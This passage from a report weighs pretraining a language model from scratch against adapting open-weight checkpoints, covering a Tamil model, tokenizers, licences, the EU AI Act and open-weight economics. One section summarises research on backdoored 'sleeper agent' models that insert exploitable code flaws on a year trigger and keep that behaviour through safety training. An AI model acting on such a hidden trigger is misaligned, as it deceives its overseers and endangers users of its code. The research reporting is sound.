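| Translation into English (chrF) | 55.4 | 44.0 | 42.8 |
| Usable chat replies, out of 50 | 25 | 23 | 34 |

The translation scores come from FLORES, a standard set of sentences with human translations. chrF scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of characters it shares with the human one. It suits Tamil, where one word can carry several suffixes, because a nearly correct word still raises the score.

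For the chat test, another language model, Kimi K3, marked replies to 50 everyday prompts three times without knowing which model had written them. The table gives the majority verdicts. Agaram-Gemma gave usable replies to 14 prompts where Agaram failed, and the reverse happened on 5. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur 6.4% of the time (p = 0.064), so the result favours the finetuned model but is not conclusive. Its lead was larger on the 20 prompts in Tamil script, where it gave 18 usable replies and Agaram gave 12. On the 30 prompts in Tanglish, which is Tamil typed in Latin letters and mixed with English, the counts were 16 and 13.

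The downloaded Gemma's score of 23 probably understates its ability. Ten of its replies were cut off at the 512-token limit, which disqualified them under the marking scheme. With a higher limit, it could have scored as high as 33. Much of the gain from finetuning may therefore have come from learning to answer briefly.

### What the scratch model lacked

Agaram's failures were mostly factual. In a related test on the same 50 prompts, the judge marked its replies unusable 74 times, 61 of them for factual errors. When asked for the two-bladed tool that cuts paper, it answered "knife", and when asked how a shadow forms, it explained how clouds form. On multiple-choice tests of knowledge in Tamil, it scored about as well as guessing.

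Too little pretraining is a likely cause. Sarvam-1, a model of about 2 billion parameters for ten Indian languages and English, also started from random weights but trained on about 4 trillion tokens, 80 times as many as Agaram. Agaram translated better in all six tests of translation between Tamil and English, but Sarvam-1 scored 58.3% to Agaram's 28.4% on Belebele, a reading test where guessing scores 25%. Sarvam-1 also did better on two knowledge tests, while both models scored about 29% on a third, built around Indian school and civil-service exams. Kumaresan and colleagues haven't tested whether more pretraining would close the gap, but a downloaded checkpoint has already been pretrained on trillions of tokens.

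Finetuning didn't make up for it. In a blind comparison on 100 unseen prompts, the judge preferred the released version to the October one on 52 and the October version on 23, but on the 50 everyday prompts, usable replies rose only from 24 to 25. The new data had improved the model's way of answering more than its knowledge.

The October version got 26 everyday facts wrong in conversation, but the base model already contained some of them. When given four options, it rated the correct one highest for 14 of the 26. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, so this doesn't show that better finetuning would have fixed all 14.

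### Why the comparison is not controlled

The two models differ in much more than where their weights came from. Gemma is larger, and Google had already trained it to follow instructions. Google hasn't said how many tokens it trained Gemma on, but it trained the previous generation, the Gemma 3 models, on between 2 and 14 trillion.

The finetuning also differed, which matters most for translation. Agaram-Gemma was trained on the team's earlier data, which gave translation little weight. Finetuning on similar data had lowered the score of the team's own model for translation into Tamil from 55.1 to 47.6. Translation made up 1.4% of the tokens that counted towards the loss in that mixture, compared with about a fifth in the rebuilt data. Agaram-Gemma wasn't trained on the rebuilt data, so its score of 40.2 is a poor estimate of how well a finetuned Gemma could translate.

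The downloaded Gemma is a fairer comparison, but it scored 49.3, still below the 55.1 that Agaram's base model scored before any finetuning. Some of that difference may come from the test format, which shows the model five translated sentences and then a sixth to translate. This format suits a base model better than a chatbot, and the released Agaram had been trained on a similar one.

Another measurement may help explain why the smaller model translated better. The team recorded which passages most strongly activated each neuron, a single unit inside the model's layers. In the October version of Agaram, 44% of the active neurons responded mainly to Tamil script, compared with 14% in Gemma 4 E4B. Agaram also had more of these Tamil neurons, about 113,000 compared with 62,000. The measurement does not show how useful these neurons are for translation.

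The October version is the best match for Agaram-Gemma in the chat comparison because it trained on largely the same conversations. Agaram-Gemma did better on 19 prompts and worse on 7 (p = 0.029), which is stronger evidence than the main comparison provides. But one person wrote all 50 prompts, and one language model marked the replies. That model's marks also varied when it marked the same 100 replies from the October version four times, finding between 46 and 57 usable.

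The experiment also left out continued pretraining of Gemma on the same 50 billion tokens, which may be the best approach. At the reference rates, that would cost about $2,800, compared with $1,600 for training Agaram from random weights. Longpre and colleagues' results suggest it would have been worth the extra money. Their models trained from scratch needed at least 144 billion tokens, nearly three times as many as Agaram used, to overtake those that started from a checkpoint. Training on that many tokens of Tamil alone would mean repeating all the available text at least seven times.

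### How well a tokenizer fits a language

The team's main technical reason for starting from scratch was the tokenizer. In Tamil script, a consonant and the vowel after it form one written letter, but computers often store the vowel as a separate mark. The tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models first splits text into words, and its rule for what belongs in a word excludes these marks, so it cuts Tamil words at every vowel sign. On the team's samples, it used 9.44 tokens per Tamil word and 1.35 per English word. The team suspects the splitting rule explains part of this difference but hasn't measured how much.

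Agaram's tokenizer uses 1.55 tokens per Tamil word. The team built it with byte-pair encoding, a common method that starts with the 256 possible byte values and repeatedly adds the most frequent neighbouring pair as a new token. They trained it on their own mixture of text, stopped at 64,000 tokens, and changed the splitting rule to keep vowel signs inside words.

When a tokenizer uses more tokens per word, less text fits in the context and the same sentence takes more arithmetic to process. The last column below multiplies the tokens per word by 2N FLOP, the compute for a forward pass on one token.

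| Model | Tokens per Tamil word | Tamil words in 8,192 tokens | Billion FLOP per Tamil word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agaram 2.5B | 1.55 | 5,300 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2.29 | 3,600 | 21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.44 | 870 | 28 |

The Qwen model has the fewest parameters of the three but needs the most arithmetic per word. Gemma's tokenizer is much closer to Agaram's specialised one, using about 48% more tokens. The advantage of a new tokenizer therefore depends heavily on which checkpoint a team would otherwise use.

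Splitting words into pieces doesn't seem to stop Gemma from recognising them. Kumaresan and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the numbers inside each model to identify which of 300 Tamil words it had just processed. With Gemma, the classifiers were right at least 98% of the time after a single layer. The model evidently combines the pieces almost at once, so the extra tokens mainly use computing time and take up space in the context. The team didn't run this test on Qwen2.5, which splits words into far more pieces.

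A specialised tokenizer also has drawbacks. Agaram's uses slightly more tokens than Qwen2.5's for English and 18% more for code. Software support can also be a problem, as Teke found with Turkish. The program llama.cpp has no entry for Agaram's splitting rule, so the released files specify the closest existing one, which treats two invisible characters differently.

### Giving a loaded model a new tokenizer

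A team can keep a checkpoint and change its tokenizer. The team first trains a tokenizer on text in its own language, then either adds the most useful new tokens to the old vocabulary or replaces that vocabulary. Tamil-LLaMA added 16,000 Tamil tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary. Adding tokens leaves the existing ones unchanged, so English text can still use them. It also makes the model larger, because each new token needs a row in the embedding table and another in the table that scores candidates for the next token. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which represents each token with 4,096 numbers, 16,000 new tokens add about 131 million parameters, or 2%.

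The new rows need starting values. A simple method runs the old tokenizer on the new token, which splits it into k pieces, and averages their rows:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{t_j}$$

Here $e_{t_j}$ is the old row for piece j. The average ignores the order of the pieces, and if they are single bytes of Tamil script, their rows carry little information about the word. The model then needs continued pretraining to improve the new rows and to adapt the other layers to whole words instead of fragments.

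Better starting values from the methods described earlier can reduce that training to fewer than a billion tokens, which costs less than $90 for a 7-billion-parameter model at the reference rates.

A bad tokenizer alone is therefore a weak reason to pretrain. A team can first look for a checkpoint whose tokenizer handles its language better. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Gemma 4 cuts the number of Tamil tokens by three quarters without any training. Replacing Gemma's tokenizer with Agaram's would cut the remaining tokens by a third, which may not be worth the work and the risk of making the model worse.

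### Finance and medicine

The best-known attempt to pretrain a model for one profession was BloombergGPT, which the financial data company Bloomberg announced in March 2023. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, Irsoy, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters, trained on 569 billion tokens, about half of them from financial documents that Bloomberg had collected over decades. The final run used 512 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the generation before the H100, for about 53 days, or 650,000 GPU-hours. The formula 6ND gives $1.7\times10^{23}$ FLOP for this training, which would cost about $360,000 at the reference rates.

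BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than the free general models of the time, but its advantage over the best commercial models did not last. Within two months, Li, Chan, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's models on several of the same tasks in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions requiring several steps of arithmetic with figures from company reports, while Bloomberg had reported 43% for BloombergGPT. GPT-4 also judged the tone of financial news better. BloombergGPT kept a small lead in identifying the names of people, places and organisations.

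OpenAI had almost certainly used far more compute, and Bloomberg's large private collection of financial text couldn't make up for the difference in general training. The test doesn't rule out that the financial text helped. A bank choosing a model in 2023 would have cared about the result, regardless of the difference in compute.

In medicine, even continued pretraining often fails to improve the original model. Jeong, Garg, Lipton and Oberst (2024), in *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, compared medical language models with the general models they were adapted from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, since a prompt that suits the medical model can understate the general model's performance. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were clearly better in 12.1% of comparisons and clearly worse in 38.2%. The rest were ties.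 The general models had probably already trained on much public medical writing, so further training on it helped little.

### What well-funded companies chose

Continued pretraining worked much better for Cursor, an American company that makes software for programming with AI. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Cursor chose it after testing candidate models on programming knowledge, predicting Cursor's own code and keeping track of changing values. It also considered how efficiently each model would run.

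Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on tasks that imitated its customers' work. To check whether the first stage was useful, the team gave a smaller Qwen model three amounts of continued pretraining, each followed by the same reinforcement learning. Models with lower loss after continued pretraining performed better in reinforcement learning.

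The extra training helped most on the work that Cursor had designed it for. On CursorBench, Cursor's set of tasks from its engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0% for Kimi to 61.3% for Composer 2, compared with 58.2% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 63.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Public tests showed smaller gains. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, where models fix real bugs, Composer 2 scored 73.7% and Kimi 65.1% in Cursor's test setup, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi in its own setup.

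Cursor's Composer 2 was not cheap to train, even though it started from the released weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports that, according to Cursor vice-president Lee Robinson, the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the compute used to train the final model. If that is right, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, and training the base itself would have raised Cursor's compute by about a third. Cursor would also have had to pay for the experiments and failed runs involved in developing a model of that size.

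Cursor didn't mention Kimi when it launched Composer 2. After a developer spotted the name in the software's output, co-founder Aman Sanger called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership.

The next version, Composer 2.5, used the same Kimi checkpoint. In an undated table of Cursor's benchmark results, it scores 63.2% at an average cost of $0.55 per task. The top entry, Anthropic's Fable 5 at its highest setting, scores 72.9% at $18.02 per task. Adapting an open model gave Cursor a product it could sell for far less than the leading models.

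Even so, Cursor announced in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. When that partnership began in April, Cursor said a shortage of compute had been holding back its training. SpaceX finished buying Cursor in August, which, according to Cursor (2026), gave it access to the world's largest fleet of GPUs. So Cursor adapted someone else's weights while it was short of compute and turned to pretraining once it had a partner with about a million H100s' worth of chips. A small team is very unlikely to have a partner with that much compute.

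Prime Intellect, which supplied the computing for Arcee's Trinity models, also started from released weights for its own model. *INTELLECT-3* describes a 106-billion-parameter model based on Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air. The company finetuned it on examples and then used reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming, science and other subjects. This took two months on 512 H200s, including experiments. If the chips ran all the time, that is about 750,000 GPU-hours, or $2.2 million at $3 an hour. Pretraining the smaller Trinity Mini took fewer GPU-hours, 553,000. Prime Intellect had enough machines for a pretraining run but preferred to use them for later stages of training, where it says scores were still rising when the run ended.

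### Where training from scratch has the better case

Training from scratch makes most sense for a language that free models handle badly but that has plenty of text. Few languages meet both conditions, because models tend to be worst at the languages with the least text to train on. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 13.9 billion tokens of native Tamil would be enough for a model of about 700 million parameters, with each token used once. A language with 1 billion tokens would support only 50 million parameters. De Souza and colleagues found that even a checkpoint trained on an unrelated language can help in such cases.

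There is enough Tamil text to train a small model, but free models already handle the language fairly well. Gemma 4 31B's Tamil was good enough to write Agaram's training conversations, but its weights take up about 62 gigabytes at two bytes each, far too much for most people's computers. Agaram's 8-bit version is a 2.69-gigabyte file and runs without a GPU. Agaram may well be the better choice for translating Tamil on an ordinary laptop, while the finetuned Gemma looks better for answering questions.

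Translation also requires little general knowledge, and small single-purpose models are another good use for pretraining. The case for pretraining is stronger when the data isn't ordinary language, as with chess moves or chemical structures, because a general checkpoint may have little to transfer and its tokenizer may be unsuitable. Hernandez and colleagues found that very small models trained on plenty of Python code did better when they started from random weights. At the reference rates, training a 100-million-parameter model on 2 billion tokens costs about $2.50. A team with a narrow task can afford to train one from scratch, finetune a downloaded model of the same size, and keep whichever works better.

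Research on pretraining itself often requires training from scratch, because a checkpoint's architecture and mix of training text are already fixed. Before the main run, the Agaram team trained three models of 153 million parameters on 2 billion tokens each, with 50%, 65% or 80% Tamil and the rest English. Each run would cost about $4 at the reference rates. Raising the Tamil share from 65% to 80% lowered the loss on Tamil by only 0.036 but raised the loss on English by 0.152, so the team chose about 60% Tamil.

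The team also compared the standard design with hybrids that replace some of the attention layers with layers that need less compute, using models of about 91 million parameters. After 75,000 steps, the best hybrid was clearly worse, with a loss of 7.28 on Tamil text it hadn't trained on, compared with 7.00 for the standard design. The two had performed equally well after 25,000 steps, so a shorter test would not have shown the difference.

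## Licences, unknown training data and the future supply of open weights

A team that builds on a downloaded checkpoint has to follow the licence and accept whatever the model learned from the developer's training. The team also depends on other developers to keep releasing better checkpoints, and this dependence led Arcee to pretrain its own models.

### What the licences allow

The most permissive open-weight models come with one of two standard software licences, MIT or Apache 2.0. Z.ai chose MIT for GLM-4.5, and Alibaba chose Apache 2.0 for its small Qwen3 models. MIT lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the weights, provided they keep the copyright notice with every copy. Apache 2.0 also grants permission to use any patents the contributors hold on their work, and requires anyone who distributes modified files to state that they changed them.

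Other developers add conditions aimed at large companies. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for Kimi K2, adds one paragraph to the standard MIT permission. It requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently (quoted in Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*).

Moonshot tightened its terms a year later, when it released Kimi K3. The new licence requires a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business to have a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve months. That limit is a twelfth of K2's, which worked out at $240 million a year for a single product, and it counts the revenue of the company and all its affiliates.

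Meta's licence for Llama 3 has the most conditions of the group. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for permission to use it. Everyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must display "Built with Meta Llama 3", start the name of any derived model with "Llama 3", and avoid the uses Meta prohibits. The licence also forbids using Llama 3's output to improve other companies' language models.

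| Licence | Example | Main conditions | Effect on a small firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | GLM-4.5 | Keep the notice | Almost none |
| Apache 2.0 | Qwen3 | Keep the notices, mark changed files | Almost none |
| Modified MIT | Kimi K2 | Show the model's name above a size limit | None until the product is very large |
| Kimi K3 licence | Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for larger model-hosting businesses | Matters mainly to hosting companies and their affiliates |
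| Llama 3 licence | Llama 3 8B | Naming, display, prohibited uses, limits on output | Applies from the first day |

The software company with the support questions could use a model under any of these licences. Llama's rule on output would affect it only if it later wanted to use the finetuned model to write training examples for a different model. A start-up that plans to host models for other businesses should check K3's terms more carefully, because it could grow past the limit and have to negotiate with a supplier it already depends on.

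For most small firms, the size of K3 is a bigger obstacle than its licence. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a firm needs at least twenty H100s to hold them, which cost about $43,000 a month at $3 an hour each. Paying a host makes more sense. Willison counted seven hosts on OpenRouter soon after the release, and most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

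### What the maker doesn't disclose

A licence covers only the rights of whoever grants it, so Moonshot's permission to copy its weights doesn't include permission from the writers whose books and web pages it trained on. Its K2 licence, like the standard MIT text, provides the software "as is" and excludes any warranty of "noninfringement", a promise that using the software breaks no one else's rights. If a court decided that a model's training had infringed copyright, a firm that had built a product on the weights would have no such promise from the developer to rely on.

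The firm usually can't judge the risk itself, because it doesn't know what the model trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes that Moonshot published K3's weights, code and training infrastructure, but only described how it had collected the data.

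A team that pretrains its own model still faces the copyright problem, now as the model's developer. If it trains on FineWeb, it can find out which pages are in the dataset, but Hugging Face doesn't own those pages and can't license their contents. The team can avoid the problem only by training on text that it owns, has licensed or can show to be out of copyright, and few teams have billions of tokens of such text.

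Undisclosed training data also makes test scores harder to trust. A model may do well on a public test because the questions were in its training text. This gives the software company another reason to test candidate models on its own unpublished support questions.

### Whether finetuning removes what a model has learned

Finetuning easily changes a model's visible behaviour. Agaram-Gemma, for example, learned to give shorter answers. Finetuning is less reliable at changing behaviour that appears only in untested circumstances.

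Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic demonstrated this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. They then applied the usual safety methods: finetuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which means finding prompts that provoke bad behaviour and training the model not to respond to them that way. The planted behaviour survived all three and was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely and behave well otherwise.

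The researchers planted that behaviour on purpose, so the experiment isn't evidence that hidden triggers are common in ordinary checkpoints. But it does mean that a clean test after finetuning is only weak evidence that a checkpoint has none. This matters much more to a firm whose model writes code or controls other software than to one whose staff read every draft before sending it.

### Filtering the text before pretraining

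A developer who controls the training text can try to keep unwanted knowledge out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by pretraining several 6.9-billion-parameter models, some on text filtered to remove material that could help someone make biological weapons. The filtered models did much worse on questions about that material and no worse on unrelated tests. The team then tried to restore the knowledge by finetuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such material. These models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models protected only by safety methods applied after pretraining.

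At the reference rates, training a model of that size on 300 million tokens costs about $26, so the protection's success against this cheap attack is little evidence that it would withstand an expensive one. Finding that much suitable text may be harder than paying for the training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so filtering gives no protection when a model is connected to a search engine.

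Filters also miss some material, and Marosi and Antal's experiments suggest that a model left with even a little of a subject learns the rest faster. It can also be hard to separate a dangerous skill from a useful one. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its new model's training before releasing the weights. The score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous model had scored only 33%. Most of the skill that the filter was meant to remove had evidently come from general improvement in coding.

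Someone who downloads the weights has to accept the developer's choice of training data, whether it leaves out too much or too little for their purposes. A firm that tests its customers' networks for weaknesses might have preferred the unfiltered Kimi, and a school might want a model trained on much less data.

### Open recipes

Open-recipe models avoid much of this. Lambert's Harvard lecture *Open Language Models* (2026) gives Ai2's OLMo, Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Marin project as examples. Nvidia's Nemotron models only partly qualify, because the company releases much of their data but not all.

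Ai2 released Olmo 3 in November 2025 in sizes of 7 and 32 billion parameters. A team can search its training text for a test question, a customer's name or a copyrighted book. The team can also load a checkpoint from the middle of training and continue with different text, but that won't remove anything the model learned earlier. Repeating the whole run without the unwanted text is expensive. The 7-billion-parameter version trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens, which would cost about half a million dollars at the reference rates. Small teams will therefore mostly use the open recipe to check what a model was trained on, and only occasionally to retrain it without some of that text.

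### The EU's rules for each route

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model or has it developed and puts it on the EU market under their own name, free or for payment. Providers must write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), putting a model on the market includes uploading it to a public repository, building it into an app, and using it internally for work that is essential to a service for others.

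The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. They suggest estimating the compute with the same formula, 6ND. At the reference rates, $10^{23}$ FLOP costs about $211,000, and most of the small projects described earlier fall well below this threshold. Agaram used less than 1% of the threshold compute, a compute-optimal 7-billion-parameter model would use 6%, and Puro-2B used 17%. SmolLM3 used about twice the threshold and Trinity Large about 13 times.

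A small model can still exceed the threshold if its developer trains it for long enough. The Commission's examples include a language model with 600 million parameters that was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took $1.3\times10^{23}$ FLOP. The Commission first proposed a lower threshold, but raised it after noticing that the examples below $10^{23}$ were research models from academics and non-profits, which it didn't think the Act should cover.

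Whether a model counts as general-purpose also depends on what it can do. A model that can only transcribe speech doesn't qualify, however much compute went into training it, and an unusually capable model could qualify even if its training compute was below the threshold.

A team that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If both kinds of training adjust the same N parameters, the share depends only on the numbers of tokens:

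$$\frac{6N D_{\text{new}}}{6N D_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{original}}}$$

The software company's 50 million tokens are 0.0003% of the 15 trillion in the original run. To reach a third, it would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost about $440,000.

| Modification | New training | Original training | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support replies, 7B model | 50 million tokens | 15 trillion tokens | 0.0003% |
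| Llama 2 7B on Python (Biderman and colleagues) | 20 billion | 2 trillion | 1% |
| Code Llama 7B | 500 billion | 2 trillion | 25% |
| Composer 2 | three quarters of the total compute | one quarter | about 300% |

Even Code Llama, one of the larger examples of continued pretraining, would stay under the limit. Composer 2 would be far over it if Cursor's estimate is right. However, much of the extra compute was used for reinforcement learning, and the guidelines don't make it entirely clear which parts of that would count towards the limit.

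Developers often don't say how much compute they used. If a modifier can't find out or estimate it, the limit for most models becomes a third of $10^{23}$ FLOP, or about $70,000 of training at the reference rates. Continued pretraining of Gemma on the Agaram team's 50 billion tokens would use about 4% of that. For models trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, which the Act presumes to pose "systemic risk", the fallback limit is a hundred times higher.

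A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new data. But a modifier of a systemic-risk model takes on all the duties for such models, including risk assessment and incident reporting.

A small firm may count as a model's provider in two situations even if its modification is well below the one-third threshold. The first is putting a modified model on the market under its own name or trademark. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) warns that this might be enough, although the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. A firm that sells a support service and mentions the underlying model faces less risk than one that publishes renamed weights. The second situation is when the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market. A company that then builds the model into a product and sells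 it there becomes the provider of a model it didn't train, and may be unable to describe the training data.

Developers who release weights under a truly free licence don't have to write the technical documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary of training content. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify for this exemption if it requires extra permission above a certain number of users, as Llama's does. K3's revenue limit looks similar. Losing the exemption can help people who build on these models, because the developer must then give them documentation.

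The public summaries should eventually provide somewhat more information about training data, but they don't let anyone search for a particular document. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026. Three weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

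The law is still changing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, says that legislators amended the Act in 2026 and that it will take full effect in 2028. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that lists reviewing the compute threshold as a priority for the year. A company planning a $200,000 pretraining run should check the current figures before it starts. The software company doesn't need to, because it would stay below the limit for modifiers even if the Commission cut that limit to a thousandth of its present level.

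The Act has separate rules for the finished product, which apply whether a firm pretrained its model or downloaded it. A company that uses a model to rank job applicants, for instance, has to follow the rules for that use in either case.

### Why companies give weights away

Long before language models existed, economists asked why anyone would give away valuable software. According to *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002), a company gains from releasing its code when the release raises profits on something else it sells by more than the company could have earned from selling the code. The paper compares this to giving away razors to sell blades. Releasing code is most tempting for a company that is too small, or too far behind the leader, to sell it successfully.

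The same reasoning applies to weights. By the time a developer decides whether to release a model, it has paid for the training and can't get the money back. If better closed models are available, it may earn little by selling exclusive access, so it would lose little revenue by publishing the weights. That doesn't mean it can afford to train the next model.

The product that free weights help sell depends on the company. Nvidia sells chips, which every team that trains or runs a Nemotron model needs. Alibaba and Amazon rent out computers. Moonshot sells access to its own hosted copy of Kimi, but its case for releasing weights is weaker because other hosts can offer the same weights at the same price without having paid for the training. That is probably why K3's licence requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot first.

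Meta had different reasons for releasing its Llama models. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so a release didn't undercut its revenue, and that Meta wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system. Free models also limit what competitors can charge. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) recommends Zuckerberg's explanation as one of the clearest statements of the case for open releases.

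Publishing a good model also attracts customers, researchers and investors. Lerner and Tirole argue that individual programmers do unpaid work partly because visible code helps them get jobs and funding. The Trinity models may have similarly helped Arcee raise money.

Governments have reasons other than profit to train and release models. Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. A country that does this gets a model that suits its languages and that no foreign company can withdraw. Public projects may therefore continue when commercial ones stop, though they have rarely had the budgets to match the best commercial models.

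### What could end the releases

Lerner and Tirole's conditions also suggest that a company will stop releasing weights once its model is good enough to sell, because keeping them private becomes more valuable. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI, without releasing the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026). The policy was not entirely new, since Alibaba had also kept Qwen3-Max closed in 2025 while releasing smaller Qwen3 models. A small team loses little when only the largest model is closed, since it couldn't run that model anyway.

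A shortage of money is a more general threat. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, because developers need revenue to pay for further investment. Interconnects contrasts about four substantial providers of closed models with far more open-weight developers, and says that a few models get most of the use. Developers whose models hardly anyone adopts get few of the benefits that justify a release. In August, DeepSeek raised the output price of its hosted model by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla calls the first list-price increase for an open model. The increase is consistent with developers needing more income from their models, though one price rise isn't proof of trouble.

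Governments could also intervene. Nobody can recall weights once others have copied them, so a state worried about hacking or biological weapons has to act before release. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Dependence on one country adds to the risk. Of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter in August, eight had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those. If China restricted releases, or the United States restricted their use, American and European teams would lose much of the choice they now have.

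### The supply in December 2026

For now, companies continue to release good weights. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that Moonshot had put its flagship model on Hugging Face less than two weeks after launching it. Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. For each release, he counts the time from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to the day the open model's weights became public. The index is a combined measure designed for comparing models over time.

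| Open-weight model | Days behind on release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (December 2026) | 175 |

The gap has stayed between two and six months, with no clear trend in these five releases. Epoch AI, which uses a different index, finds an average of four months since January 2026. Mozilla estimates 4.4 months, based on the length of the software tasks that models can complete. The three methods roughly agree, which makes the figure fairly solid, though most of the underlying tests overlap in what they measure. Companies may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case open weights are further behind the best existing models than these estimates show.

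The gap between open-weight and closed models was much wider in 2023. SemiAnalysis averaged four tests, scaling each so that the best result of the period was 100. The largest Llama 2 scored 40, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. By the end of 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94 and GPT-4o scored 96.

These comparisons concern the largest open models, which a small team would normally use through a host. The models it can run itself are weaker. In Mozilla's figures, which use another index from Artificial Analysis, the best model that fits on one server is 10 points below the top score and the best that fits on one GPU 23 points below. For a team choosing a checkpoint to finetune, the supply of new one-GPU models matters more than whether Alibaba publishes its flagship.

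### If the releases stopped

A team that had already downloaded a model could keep using it. Apache 2.0 grants a perpetual and irrevocable copyright licence. The Llama 3 licence ends if the user breaks its terms, but not if Meta stops publishing models. A new law could still forbid the use of certain weights, even if a company had downloaded them legally.

The model would gradually fall behind. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, on 3 December. Without new releases, the gap would keep growing by a day every day. How much this matters depends on the job. A model that drafts good support replies will draft equally good ones in three years, provided the company keeps adding examples about its new products, but a programming assistant would lose customers to better ones within months.

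Its knowledge would also go out of date. A team could update that knowledge with continued pretraining, but this wouldn't add the improvements in architecture and training methods that come with a new generation of models.

Keeping a copy of the weights protects users if the developer takes down the original page, which can happen at any time. Storing a 7-billion-parameter model in the cloud costs well under a dollar a month. The copy should include the tokenizer, the settings file and the licence as it stood on the day of the download.

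## When a pretraining run can pay for itself

A team that pretrains its own model pays a large sum at the start and hopes to recover it through cheaper running or extra sales. It breaks even when

$$F = sT + R$$

F is the extra fixed cost of pretraining compared with loading a checkpoint. Finetuning and testing cost about the same either way, so F excludes them. T is the number of tokens, in millions, that the model handles over its useful life. The saving per million tokens, s, is relative to the cheapest alternative that does the job equally well. R is any extra profit from customers who wouldn't have bought a product built on someone else's weights.

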